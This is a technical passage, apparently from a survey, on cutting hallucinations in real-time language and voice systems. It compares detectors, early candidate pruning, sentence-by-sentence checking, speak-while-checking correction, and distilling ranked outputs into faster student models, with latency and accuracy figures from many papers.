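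Detectors can be this fast. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured averages of 60 and 81 milliseconds per response for two of them on a data-centre chip. The vLLM project introduced a detector called HaluGate in December 2025, which works in three steps:

1. A small classifier decides whether the question needs fact-checking at all, so that requests for poems or code skip the rest.
2. A second model reads the source, the question and the answer, and marks unsupported tokens.
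3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the source. It discards false alarms and separates contradictions from claims that the source doesn't mention.

vLLM gives a typical total of 76 milliseconds, rising to 162 in slow cases. But it also says that step 2 takes about 125 milliseconds with a 4,000-token source and 365 with a 16,000-token one, so the lower total probably applies to short sources.

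HaluGate's accuracy is a bigger problem than its speed. The model in step 2 has an F1 score of only 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its marks are wrong. Step 3 can remove wrong marks but doesn't check the passages that step 2 missed, so a system that generated a new answer only after a HaluGate warning would leave nearly half of the hallucinations in place. HaluGate also needs a document or a tool's output to check against. Without one, it can only label a factual answer as unverified.

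When no source is available, a system could use semantic entropy as the warning, though this requires several samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number by taking more samples for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. This approach matched the detection quality of the original method with 59% of the samples.

### Dropping weak candidates early

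In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) can start many more candidates than the hardware could finish, because each candidate's cache is small at first and grows with every token.

1. The system starts so many candidates that the chip would run out of memory before they were complete.
2. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores every unfinished candidate.
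3. The system drops the lowest-scoring ones, for example half of them, and continues the rest.
4. It repeats this whenever memory fills up, and finally outputs the finished candidate with the highest score.

With Llama-3-8B, one chip was enough to reach reward scores that required 16 to 32 chips with ordinary best-of-N. Latency was similar, so this reduces the hardware needed but leaves the user's wait about the same.

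Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the outputs of Speculative Rejection and the best of 3,840 candidates with the best of 120. Averaged over three models, it preferred Speculative Rejection 66.2% of the time and the best of 3,840 62.9% of the time. With Mistral-7B, however, Speculative Rejection did worse, at 69.4% against 76.1%. The method also helped less with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter replies allow fewer rounds of rejection. On a phone call, ten 60-token candidate replies would finish long before memory filled up, so the method would never reject any.

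Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, choose much earlier and without a reward model. Their method, self-truncation best-of-N, generates candidates until no two are identical, then continues all of them for another 20 tokens. At each of these steps, it calculates a number $F_i$ for each candidate, which summarizes how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. It then picks the candidate closest to the others, meaning the one with the lowest

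$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} (F_i - F_j)^2$$

The system takes a kind of majority vote before any answer is complete, finishing the candidate it picked most often and abandoning the rest.

It roughly halved the latency of full best-of-N and cut memory use by over 90%, not counting the model's weights. With ten or more candidates, accuracy was as good or better on three tests of reasoning and knowledge, and slightly worse on competition mathematics. When the researchers compared the candidates' wording or meaning instead of the model's internal activity, the choice was about as good as a random one.

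Choosing early also restores streaming, because only one candidate remains. In the paper's illustration, five candidates had all diverged by token 18, so the choice came at token 38 of a 359-token answer. On the phone call, choosing at token 38 would reduce the wait for the first word from 1.77 seconds to about 1.14.

### Why unfinished text is hard to judge

Early scores work well when a response's opening words indicate the quality of the whole. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help robbing a bank account. One response began by refusing and scored 2.92 when unfinished and 8.19 when complete. Another began to explain how hackers work and scored −1.88 when unfinished and −0.50 when complete.

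An error such as a false date may appear anywhere in an answer, so checking a candidate before it is finished can miss it. Suppose an answer has four sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of containing an error. About 66% of answers will be entirely correct. If a perfect checker reads only the first sentence and the system drops every candidate that fails, 73% of the remaining candidates will be correct when finished, because most errors occur in the three sentences that haven't been written yet.

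The slot rules can also penalize unfinished text too soon, since a reply about Call of Duty that hasn't mentioned the developer may do so in its next sentence. And a single word can make a summary unfaithful. For the vaccine article in the survey by Ji and colleagues, a summary that begins "Clinical trials have started in" may still be faithful, but not if the next word is "China".

Rankers trained on complete texts judge unfinished ones badly, as Wan and colleagues found with summaries. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the score the finished response will get. The model's own confidence is also less informative early on. *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) found that mathematics solutions barely differed in confidence at the very start, and that differences over whole solutions were more informative.

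Dropping a candidate only for an error it has already made is probably safer for faithfulness than dropping it for a low overall score.

### Choosing one sentence at a time

A complete sentence is easier to check than a fragment, and a system can speak it as soon as it passes the check. Suppose the 60-token reply on the phone call consists of four sentences of 15 tokens each. The system writes ten versions of the first sentence in parallel, ranks them and starts speaking the top-ranked one after 0.78 seconds. That sentence takes four seconds to say, and the next one is ready in about half a second, so the caller hears no further gaps.

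Ranking sentence by sentence can also avoid more errors in long answers than ranking whole answers. Suppose a model gets each sentence right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. Only about 1% of its 20-sentence answers will be free of errors, and a set of ten complete answers will include an error-free one 11% of the time. If the model instead generates ten versions of each sentence and a perfect ranker chooses among them, the final answer will almost certainly be free of errors.

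The best-known experiments repair one sentence at a time instead of ranking several versions. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) have the model write a sentence, list the claims in it and turn each into a yes/no question. The model answers these from memory or from search results. If a claim is false or has no support, the model rewrites the sentence before continuing. In long answers, EVER adds a "not sure" warning to any claim that still lacks support.

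Kang and colleagues tested Ever on 183 biographies. The table shows the percentage of facts that a separate checker found to be supported.

| Model | No checking | Ever, from memory | Ever, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.3 | 47.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 |

Search accounts for most of the improvement, and it's less clear how much comes from working sentence by sentence. Without search, Ever scored 72.9 on an older Llama model, compared with 71.4 for a method that checks the finished answer. With search, Ever beat a system that repairs finished text by 20 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two systems also check facts differently.

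Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, compare correcting an answer sentence by sentence with correcting it once it is complete. In the first method, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B judges each new sentence true or false, and GPT-4o rewrites the false ones. The second method rewrites the whole answer if it contains an error. Quality was almost identical, but rewriting single sentences generated about 40% fewer new tokens on one dataset and 32% fewer on the other. Ko and colleagues report that it was 1.95 times as fast, although they couldn't run the models simultaneously as a live system would.

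The checker also matters, because a weak one can make a strong model's answers worse. On ambiguous questions without documents, repair raised Mistral 7B's score from 26.4 to 32.3 but lowered GPT-4o's from 35.7 to 32.2. LLaMA-3.1 8B also ended at 32.2. Three such different models would hardly end with nearly the same score unless the checker had rejected most of their sentences, leaving GPT-4o's rewrites to determine the result.

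Fixing errors early stops them from spreading. Ko and colleagues attribute errors in about 37.6% of answers to an earlier mistake in the same answer. But approving a wrong sentence is harmful, because later sentences build on it and the system can't take back what it has already spoken. The best first sentence may also lead to a worse reply, much as greedy decoding can miss the most probable output. For example, a ranker might select an opening that leaves no natural place for the developer's name, and the omission would become apparent only at the end.

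*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) works with even smaller pieces. It uses a reference model with broader knowledge to find suspect tokens, and resamples only those.

### Signals from inside the generator

Every method so far that relies on a separate ranker has to run a second model or a set of rules. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, take the evidence from the generator instead. Their models, T5 and BART, have one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. For each new token, the writing part assigns a weight to every input token, a mechanism called cross-attention. Their method, SeaGuide, uses these weights to track which slots the text has mentioned:

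- A very high weight in the first layer shows that the text has just repeated a value word for word.
- A moderate weight in the lower layers suggests that a paraphrase is coming, such as "distasteful" for a poor rating.
- If a slot still has some weight when the model is about to stop, the text has probably left it out. SeaGuide then cancels any paraphrase it had recorded for that slot.

Beam search produces ten candidates, and SeaGuide chooses the one with the fewest missing or incorrect slots, using probability to break ties. The table shows the slot error rates for the smallest T5 model.

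| Method | ViGGO (games) | E2E (restaurants) | MultiWOZ (several subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.65% | 1.60% | 1.15% |
| Beam search | 0.95% | 2.85% | 1.06% |
| Beam search with SeaGuide | 0.49% | 0.04% | 0.60% |
| Beam search with slot rules | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.41% |

The comparison unfairly favors the slot rules because they are also used to grade the outputs. SeaGuide is no faster than the rules, and on a GPU it took 11–18% longer. It does save developers time, since the rules took dozens of hours to write. SeaGuide still needs ten finished candidates, so the system still can't stream its output.

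SeaGuide cannot detect arbitrary inventions either. An invented soundtrack award corresponds to nothing in the input, and Juraska and Walker see no reason why the weights should reveal it. SeaGuide also makes mistakes on yes/no slots. For example, it accepted a reply that a game was not available on Linux when the record listed it as available.

Newer methods monitor the generator's internal activity as it produces text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to estimate the risk of hallucination, and the system declines to answer if the risk is too high. Without monitoring, one model attempted about 80% of a set of factual questions, and under 30% of those answers were correct. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of attempted answers but left more questions unanswered.

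Calibration-aware generation trains the model to judge its own reasoning. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable ones. To create the training data, they checked the claims in each step against search results and had GPT-5 remove the unreliable content from the answers. The trained model generates only one output, so it selects among reasoning steps instead of complete candidates.

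The table shows results for three models. The factuality score, averaged over five tests, combines the share of supported claims with the number of correct claims.

| Model | Factuality score | Decoding time | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 66.1 | 62.9 s → 47.0 s | −56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 70.6 | 58.5 s → 36.6 s | −63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 73.1 | 50.6 s → 40.1 s | −61% |

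Luo and colleagues report factuality gains of up to 13% and decoding time reductions of up to 37%. The factuality figure is closer to a best case than a typical one, since the largest gain in their main results was 12.9 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on biographies.

The time saving comes mostly from shorter answers, since the reasoning shrank by only 3–13%. Even 37 seconds is far too slow for a conversation. The score penalizes answers with too few correct claims, but correct claims beyond a set number add nothing, so it may not reflect everything the user loses when answers get shorter. The same tool, VeriScore, produced the training labels and graded the results, so the gains may partly reflect its quirks.

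### Checking while the system speaks

A voice system can avoid the wait by checking its answer while it speaks. This works because models generate text much faster than people talk. In the system Dinne and colleagues built at Giga, each finished sentence goes to both the speech synthesizer and a reasoning model that looks for errors. If the model finds an error before the caller hears it, the system replaces the audio without comment. If the caller has already heard the error, the agent says "Actually, let me correct that" and gives the right answer.

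A 30-word reply takes 10 to 12 seconds to say and the check takes about three, so the caller will hear roughly the first eight words before the check finishes. The system can remove errors later in the reply without the caller noticing, but not errors in a reply so short that it ends before the check does.

In Giga's example, the agent says "Your copay for specialist visits is $0" when the true amount is $40. Dinne and colleagues present this as an error caught in time. But at the speaking rate they use, the six words before the amount take only 2 to 2.4 seconds, so the caller would probably hear "$0" before a three-second check finished.

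Giga says this system reduced hallucinations from 4–5% of turns to under 1%, over 1.2 million turns of live calls. In the lower figure, an error counts as fixed even if the caller heard it before the correction. The figure also excludes errors that both the detector and the company's quality reviewers missed, and Dinne and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many there are.

A spoken correction may not undo the harm. Dinne and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often still rely on false information after a retraction, even when they understand and remember the retraction. The model also hedged twice as often in later turns when notes about past errors stayed in the conversation record, so Giga now deletes each note after use.

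A faster detector would protect more of the reply. Infinitus' *The 'GhostEdit' test* describes a similar system that the company tried on a small number of simulated calls but has not deployed. Its detector took 92 milliseconds on average, and about 200 when it found an error. Corrections began 224 to 251 milliseconds after the incorrect audio ended, so in those cases the listener had already heard the whole mistake. The reason is unclear, since a verdict within 200 milliseconds should usually arrive before the agent finishes the sentence. Infinitus also planted the errors itself, as simple mismatches with a knowledge base. Giga had also tried a lightweight classifier and found that it caught obvious inventions but missed subtler errors, such as offering a refund when the instructions forbid refunds.

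## Training a faster model on the selected outputs

The methods in the previous section all do extra work while the user waits. A developer could instead generate and rank candidates before the system goes live, then train a model on the highest-ranked ones. If the training succeeds, the model's first attempt is usually good enough to use.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledged that generating and ranking ten replies may not suit real-time use of their dialogue system, and planned to fine-tune a smaller model on the ranked replies "without the need for overgeneration". Their paper doesn't test this plan, so the evidence in this section comes from other tasks, such as writing weather reports, summarizing and translating.

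Small models can learn to write accurately about video games without generating several outputs to choose from. Juraska and Walker's smallest T5 model, trained on thousands of ViGGO examples, got only 1.65% of slots wrong with greedy decoding. But when Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 human-written examples per dialogue act, only 40% of the replies were perfect before ranking. A small model probably needs thousands of examples, and ranked outputs are an easy way to get them.

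### The procedure

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the generator and the ranker together.

1. Collect inputs, such as game records. They don't need human-written replies.
2. Generate N candidates for each input $x$ and keep the one that the ranker scores highest, $\hat{y}$.
3. Discard the input if even the winner fails a filter.
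4. Fine-tune the student on the $m$ pairs that remain, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student gives to the winning output.

5. At run time, the student writes one reply, and the system can stream it.

Steps 1 to 4 happen only once. Generating ten 60-token candidates for each of 5,000 inputs takes three million tokens. A live system that writes one reply instead of ten saves 540 tokens each time, so it makes up for those three million after about 5,600 replies, not counting the compute used for ranking and training. No user is waiting during steps 1 to 4, so the ranker can be slow and N can be large.

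Distillation can save time in two ways. A smaller student model takes less time per token. A student that needs only one attempt makes the other candidates and the ranker unnecessary, so the system can stream its output again. Ramirez and colleagues want both savings, but many experiments test only one.

### A smaller model for weather reports

Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021) made the model smaller in *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*. Their system at Facebook answers questions about the weather. Given a record that contrasts sun on Saturday with rain on Sunday, it might write "It will be sunny on Saturday but it'll rain on Sunday."

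The researchers had 31,400 weather inputs without replies. For their main comparison, they used only 250 human-written weather replies, plus examples about reminders, alarms and the time. They fine-tuned BART large on this data to write replies, and fine-tuned a second copy to reconstruct the input from a reply. If a reply leaves out Sunday's rain, the second model should produce an input without it, which won't match the original.

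The generator wrote one reply per input, so there was nothing to rank. Replies with an exact match were added to the training data, and the next cycle used a generator trained on the larger set. The first cycle added more than 13,500 replies, the second 5,000 and the third 1,400. Over a third of the inputs still had no accepted reply. These were presumably the harder ones, so the training data has few examples of the kind the student most needs. Any filter in step 3 of the procedure has this side effect.

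Heidari and colleagues then trained smaller models on the large model's replies. The table shows the median latency on a data-centre chip and how often people judged replies to 493 difficult inputs both correct and grammatical.

| Model | Layers for reading the input | Layers for writing the reply | Median latency | Correct and grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART large | 12 | 12 | 935 ms | 85.2% |
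| BART base | 6 | 6 | 525 ms | 80.3% |
| Small BART, balanced | 3 | 3 | 253 ms | 78.9% |
| Small BART, short writer | 5 | 1 | 114 ms | 79.5% |
| LSTM (an older kind of network) | 1 | 1 | 34 ms | 78.5% |

Both small versions of BART have six layers, but the one with fewer decoder layers is more than twice as fast as the other. The encoder layers process the input once, while the decoder layers run again for every output token, so removing decoder layers saves much more time than removing encoder layers.

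Heidari and colleagues consider a median of 100 milliseconds a reasonable limit for a live system. The faster small BART is slightly over that limit and the LSTM is well under it. The LSTM's one-point deficit could be due to chance, since there were only 493 inputs. The researchers preferred the small BART because the rule-based check in the LSTM system they compared it with rejected 14.4% of replies, while the trained classifier used with the small BART rejected only 3.6%. They don't report how the LSTM performs with that classifier.

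They added a cache to get under the limit. It stores past replies and returns one in 9 milliseconds when a request repeats. Placeholders make repeats more common. If the model writes "rain on weekday_1" and the program fills in the day afterwards, Saturday and Sunday can share an entry. Placeholders also keep the model from miscopying temperatures.

Heidari and colleagues expected about 60% of requests to hit the cache, and wrote that this would bring the median down to 51 milliseconds, a 64% improvement. But 51 is the weighted average of 9 milliseconds for a hit and 114 for a miss, and it is 55% below 114. The median would be about 9 milliseconds, since most requests hit the cache. The other 40% still take at least 114, so the model has to be fast as well. A cache could also store an output chosen by slowly ranking many candidates, and later users would get it with no extra delay.

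### The small filter that stays at run time

The reverse model is too slow for live use, so Heidari and colleagues trained two classifiers to reject bad replies. They used replies that had passed the reverse model as good examples. To make bad ones, they blanked out words in replies and had BART fill the gaps.

They tested the classifiers on 493 replies from the small BART, of which 83 were incorrect, and set both to accept 94.9% of the correct replies.

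| Check | Median latency | Incorrect replies caught | Accepted replies that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0% | 83.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 8 ms | 40.9% | 88.8% |
| RoBERTa (a larger pretrained model) | 100 ms | 54.2% | 90.9% |

The slower classifier catches only 11 more of the 83 errors than the faster one and nearly doubles the wait. The faster one still misses most errors. On more realistic inputs, however, a similar student model was right 97.8% of the time before any check, and a classifier raised its accuracy to 98.8%.

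The fast classifier raised the small BART's accuracy on the difficult inputs from 75.0% to 88.7% when the reverse-model test graded the replies automatically, more than twice the gain in the table. The classifier had learned from replies that passed the same kind of test, so this is another case of a selector looking best on its own measure.

### The same model with one attempt instead of ten

Wan and colleagues did the opposite with their news summaries. Their student has the same 406 million parameters as the teacher, so any time saved comes from dropping the extra candidates. The student learns from two summaries of each article, the human-written one $y$ and the one the teacher selected, $y_{\text{gen}}$:

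$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{gen}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the article. Each term is a cross-entropy, which is low when the student assigns that summary a high probability. Wan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so both summaries count equally. This probably limits the student's improvement, because most of the human-written summaries in XSum contain hallucinations.

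The table gives the results on XSum. ROUGE-L measures how much of the human-written summary's wording reappears in the same order.

| System | DAE errors | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 65.35% | 36.16 | 0.39 |
| Teacher, ranking ten candidates | 56.33% | 36.46 | 0.77 |
| Student of the ranking teacher | 58.78% | 36.59 | 0.47 |
| Teacher, lookahead | 52.50% | 35.91 | 3.00 |
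| Student of the lookahead teacher | 58.02% | 36.52 | 0.49 |

The student trained on the ranking teacher's outputs kept nearly three quarters of the improvement and cut the time by 39%. It should be as fast as the ordinary model, since both are the same size and use greedy decoding. The 0.08-second difference between them may come from longer summaries or variation between runs. The lookahead teacher was clearly better than the ranking teacher, but its student was barely better than the ranking teacher's student.

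The ranking teacher's 56.33% also differs from the 51.48% in the paper's main results for ranking, probably because the teacher used a simpler ranker. Its FactCC score is 22.47, well below the combined ranker's 40.11. Its BS-Fact score is 0.7 points above plain beam search, the same gain as choosing by BS-Fact alone. If the teacher did choose by BS-Fact alone, DAE played no part in selecting the training summaries, which makes the student's lower DAE error rate more convincing.

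Wan and colleagues then used the student as the next generator, ranked its candidates, trained a new student, and repeated this.

| Round | DAE errors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.78% | 36.59 |
| 2 | 54.01% | 35.95 |
| 3 | 50.66% | 35.09 |
| 4 | 47.83% | 34.32 |
| 5 | 45.85% | 33.60 |

The student made fewer errors than the original teacher by the second round, and by the fourth it made fewer than either ranking or lookahead alone did on XSum in the paper's main results. ROUGE-L fell steadily, from the teacher's 36.46 to 33.60. Some of that drop is harmless, since a faithful summary shouldn't match a reference summary that contains hallucinations. But BS-Fact gives higher scores to summaries whose words resemble the article's, so the students may also have learned to copy more. Human ratings of the later students would help settle this, but the paper's human evaluation covers only the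 methods without distillation.

### Does the gain come from selection?

A student model might improve just from extra training. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues tested this in *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023), using translation models of 375 million parameters. They generated 256 translations of each English sentence and trained the student on the one that a quality-estimation model scored highest. For comparison, they also trained on unselected translations from ordinary beam search.

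The scores in the table come from COMET, a different automatic measure from the one used to choose the translations. Every student model uses beam search at run time.

| Training data for the student | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.79 | 47.04 |
| Its own beam search translations | 57.08 | 47.04 |
| Its own best of 256 | 59.63 | 51.39 |
| Human translations of the same sentences | 60.95 | 50.96 |
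| Its own best of 256, for 200,000 web sentences | 60.49 | 53.73 |
| PaLM 2's best of 256, for 200,000 web sentences | 62.34 | 60.63 |

Training on unselected translations didn't help. (The Japanese score is unchanged because the researchers kept the original model when no version beat it on the development data.) The gain in the third row must therefore come from selection. The German student scored slightly higher than the 59.21 that the original model reached by ranking 256 candidates at run time.

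The last row combines both kinds of saving, because PaLM 2 is much larger than the student. For Japanese, where only 1,000 sentences had human translations for fine-tuning, training on PaLM 2's selected translations improved the student far more than training on the human ones.

Professional translators confirmed the ranking of five German systems. They scored errors by severity, so lower scores are better. The original model scored 1.422, which fell to 1.289 when it ranked 256 candidates. Training on human translations lowered the score to 1.183, and further training on that model's own selected translations lowered it to 1.099. These scores cover all kinds of translation error, so they don't measure the change in hallucinations alone.

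Finkelstein and colleagues also tried choosing the translation most similar to the other candidates. This takes over 65,000 comparisons per sentence, which is impractical in a live system but possible in advance. For German, this method scored lower than quality estimation when the small model was trained on its own outputs (58.02 against 59.63), but higher when it was trained on PaLM 2's (63.51 against 62.34). The researchers suggest that agreement among candidates is informative only when the candidates are good.

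With greedy decoding, the student in the third row scored 59.58 for German, almost the same as with beam search, but random sampling lowered its score to 55.91. A live system can therefore use greedy decoding, which is easy to stream.

### Learning from the rejected candidates

Preference training learns from the candidates that lost as well as the winners, so it uses information that training on winners alone ignores. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored them for truthfulness, and paired them up. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, which gives up to 13,320 comparisons without human labels.

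They trained on these with direct preference optimization. Let $g(y)$ be the amount by which this training has raised the log-probability that the model gives to an answer $y$. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the student makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original model.

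The researchers scored truthfulness in two ways. One was the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. For the other, which used no reference text, a program turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data.

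| Training | Biographies, true | Biographies, false | Medical, true | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Preferences from model confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |

The training can't have taught the model facts about the test subjects, so it must have changed which facts the model stated. Selecting outputs using Wikipedia led to biographies with more true claims and fewer false ones. Selecting them by confidence reduced both true and false claims, and Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware training had a similar tradeoff.

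Tian and colleagues also used the Wikipedia score to grade the results, but they had people check some of them. For an older Llama model, people rated 58.2% of the claims in biographies correct before preference training and 84.6% after, about the same gain as the automatic score showed. Human ratings also confirmed an improvement in medical answers, but the gain was 17.6 points, compared with 27.2 by the automatic score.

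The trained models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, and some of their biographies gave the facts out of chronological order. These weaknesses would matter more in a voice agent than in an encyclopedia.

### Imitating best-of-N directly

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the student to match the distribution of best-of-N outputs. As explained earlier, selection multiplies an output's original probability by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the model's outputs that score below it.

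BOND combines fine-tuning on winners, as described above, with reinforcement learning on the student's own outputs, where the reward is approximately $\log u$. Used alone, fine-tuning tends to spread the student's probability too widely, and reinforcement learning can make its outputs too alike.

Because of the logarithm, training pushes the student away from bad outputs more strongly than it pushes it toward excellent ones. Moving an output from the bottom 1% to the bottom 2% raises the reward as much as moving it from the middle to the very top. The reward also depends only on rank, so an output that the reward model scores far above the rest gets no more reward than one that narrowly comes first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the student less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

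Large values of N would make training slow, so BOND works in small steps. Choosing the best of two outputs from a model that already imitates best-of-two is equivalent to choosing the best of four from the original. Ten such steps are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the practical version, the system generates one output from the student and two from a slowly updated copy of it, and penalizes the student's output by $\log 16$ only if it scores below both. An output of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 2$, the same as under the ideal reward.

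In a test on XSum with an entailment model as the reward, training toward a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, while repeated small steps kept improving the score. The entailment model is also the ranker, so its score doesn't show how faithful the summaries became. Google used the method to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

By the same arithmetic, Wan and colleagues' five rounds of choosing the best of ten would ideally amount to choosing the best of 100,000. Their rounds were weaker than that because they used beam search and kept the human-written summaries in the training data. Repeated distillation can therefore over-optimize a flawed ranker even if each round uses few candidates.

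### Facts the student doesn't know

If the input contains all the facts the reply needs, as a weather record does, the student can learn to copy them. Questions without a source are riskier, because the training answers may contain facts the student never learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the prompt and temperature. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of question-and-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts.

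The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them did harm. Accuracy on new questions fitted a simple formula,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

in percent, where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that were known and unknown facts the model had learned to answer. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had memorized them all, its accuracy on questions it had previously always answered correctly fell to 55.8%. Stopping early kept it at 95.6%. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

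This is probably because the model learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes later work that supports this explanation, in which models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of training examples whose answers they hadn't known.

This is a reason to let the student generate its own candidates. If it produced the right answer even once, it had already learned the fact at least partly. The best training set in the experiment consisted of facts that the model sometimes, but not always, got right with greedy decoding, and ranking is good at finding the right answers for such facts. A very large N is less attractive because it also turns up facts the model rarely gets right. Training on facts that appeared only in random samples gave lower accuracy, which fell further with long training.

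A larger teacher is more likely to supply facts the smaller model doesn't know, but its answers may also be better. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, compared the two options on questions about a Samsung television manual. They trained Llama 3 8B on 416 question-and-answer pairs written either by that model or by GPT-4o. The model could read the relevant passage of the manual in training and in use. Three annotators then labelled 100 answers from each system.

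| System | Answers with hallucinations | Answers without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 13 | 75 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 9 | 88 |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's pairs | 9 | 78 |
| Llama trained on its own pairs | 7 | 82 |
| Llama trained on its own pairs and refusals | 6 | 91 |

The small model did about as well when trained on its own answers as on GPT-4o's. The differences in hallucinations are small enough to be due to chance, and only the last system gave significantly more error-free answers than the untrained model. GPT-4o corrected both sets of training answers, so the small model did not learn from its own work alone. The experiment also involved no ranking, so it compares sources of training data, not ways of selecting it.

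A further test suggests that it matters how familiar the training text is to the student model, Llama. Lewis and colleagues mixed the two training sets, choosing for each half the pairs to which Llama assigned the highest probability relative to the alternative. The manual supported 91.0% of the resulting model's claims, compared with 88.3% for a model trained on the opposite mixture. A developer could have the ranker choose, among equally accurate candidates, the one to which the student assigns the highest probability.

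Another remedy is to train the model to decline questions it can't answer. For the last row of the table, Lewis and colleagues paired 100 questions with the wrong passage and trained the model to reply that it couldn't find the information. Gekhman and colleagues took the training questions the model couldn't answer and replaced their answers with "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown to the model, the version trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right when training stopped early. The version trained with "I don't know" answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22.

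### Blind spots and unfamiliar inputs

The student also learns any errors the ranker misses. In the ViGGO experiment, the best ranking function probably let through 26 hallucinations in 360 replies. At that rate, 5,000 training replies would contain about 360 hallucinations, and the student might learn to mention an invented award now and then. Repeated rounds can make any flaw that the ranker favours much more common.

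A poor checker can be worse than no checker. When Lewis and colleagues trained a model on Llama's uncorrected answers to human-written questions, 88.0% of the model's claims were supported. The share was 89.7% when GPT-4o corrected the answers before training, but only 82.0% when Llama 3 70B corrected them. A person therefore needs to check a sample of the selected outputs before training begins, while mistakes are still easy to remove.

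Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem for a student, which needs new training data to move to a new subject, while a prompted model with a ranker needs ten examples and some new slot rules. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested models tuned for factuality with several preference methods and found that they did poorly on questions unlike those in training, mainly because training had changed their predictions too little on such questions. The paper proposes also training on preferences about individual facts. Tian and colleagues tested their models on new subjects, but with the same kind of questions as in training, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar questions.

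Finally, distillation removes the check on each reply. The original system compares every candidate with the record before the user sees it, whereas the student sends its reply unchecked, even on the inputs it handles worst. Keeping a small filter solves part of this problem, and a smaller student leaves time to run it.

In the phone call example, the caller heard the large model's streamed reply after 0.40 seconds and the best of ten replies after 1.77 seconds. A student model that is faster by the same ratio as Heidari and colleagues' small BART could read the prompt and generate all 60 tokens in 0.17 seconds. With an 8-millisecond filter and 0.1 seconds to start the speech, the caller would hear a fully checked reply after 0.28 seconds. With the 100-millisecond classifier instead of the filter, the wait would be 0.37 seconds, still shorter than for the large model's streamed reply.

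If the filter rejects a reply, the system can use a template or go back to the large model and rank ten candidates. At the weather system's 3.6% rejection rate, going back to the large model would raise the average wait to about 0.34 seconds, although the few callers affected would wait nearly two seconds. The filter should learn from different data than the ranker did, such as human labels on the student's own mistakes. Otherwise it will tend to accept the same hallucinations that got past the ranker into the training data.
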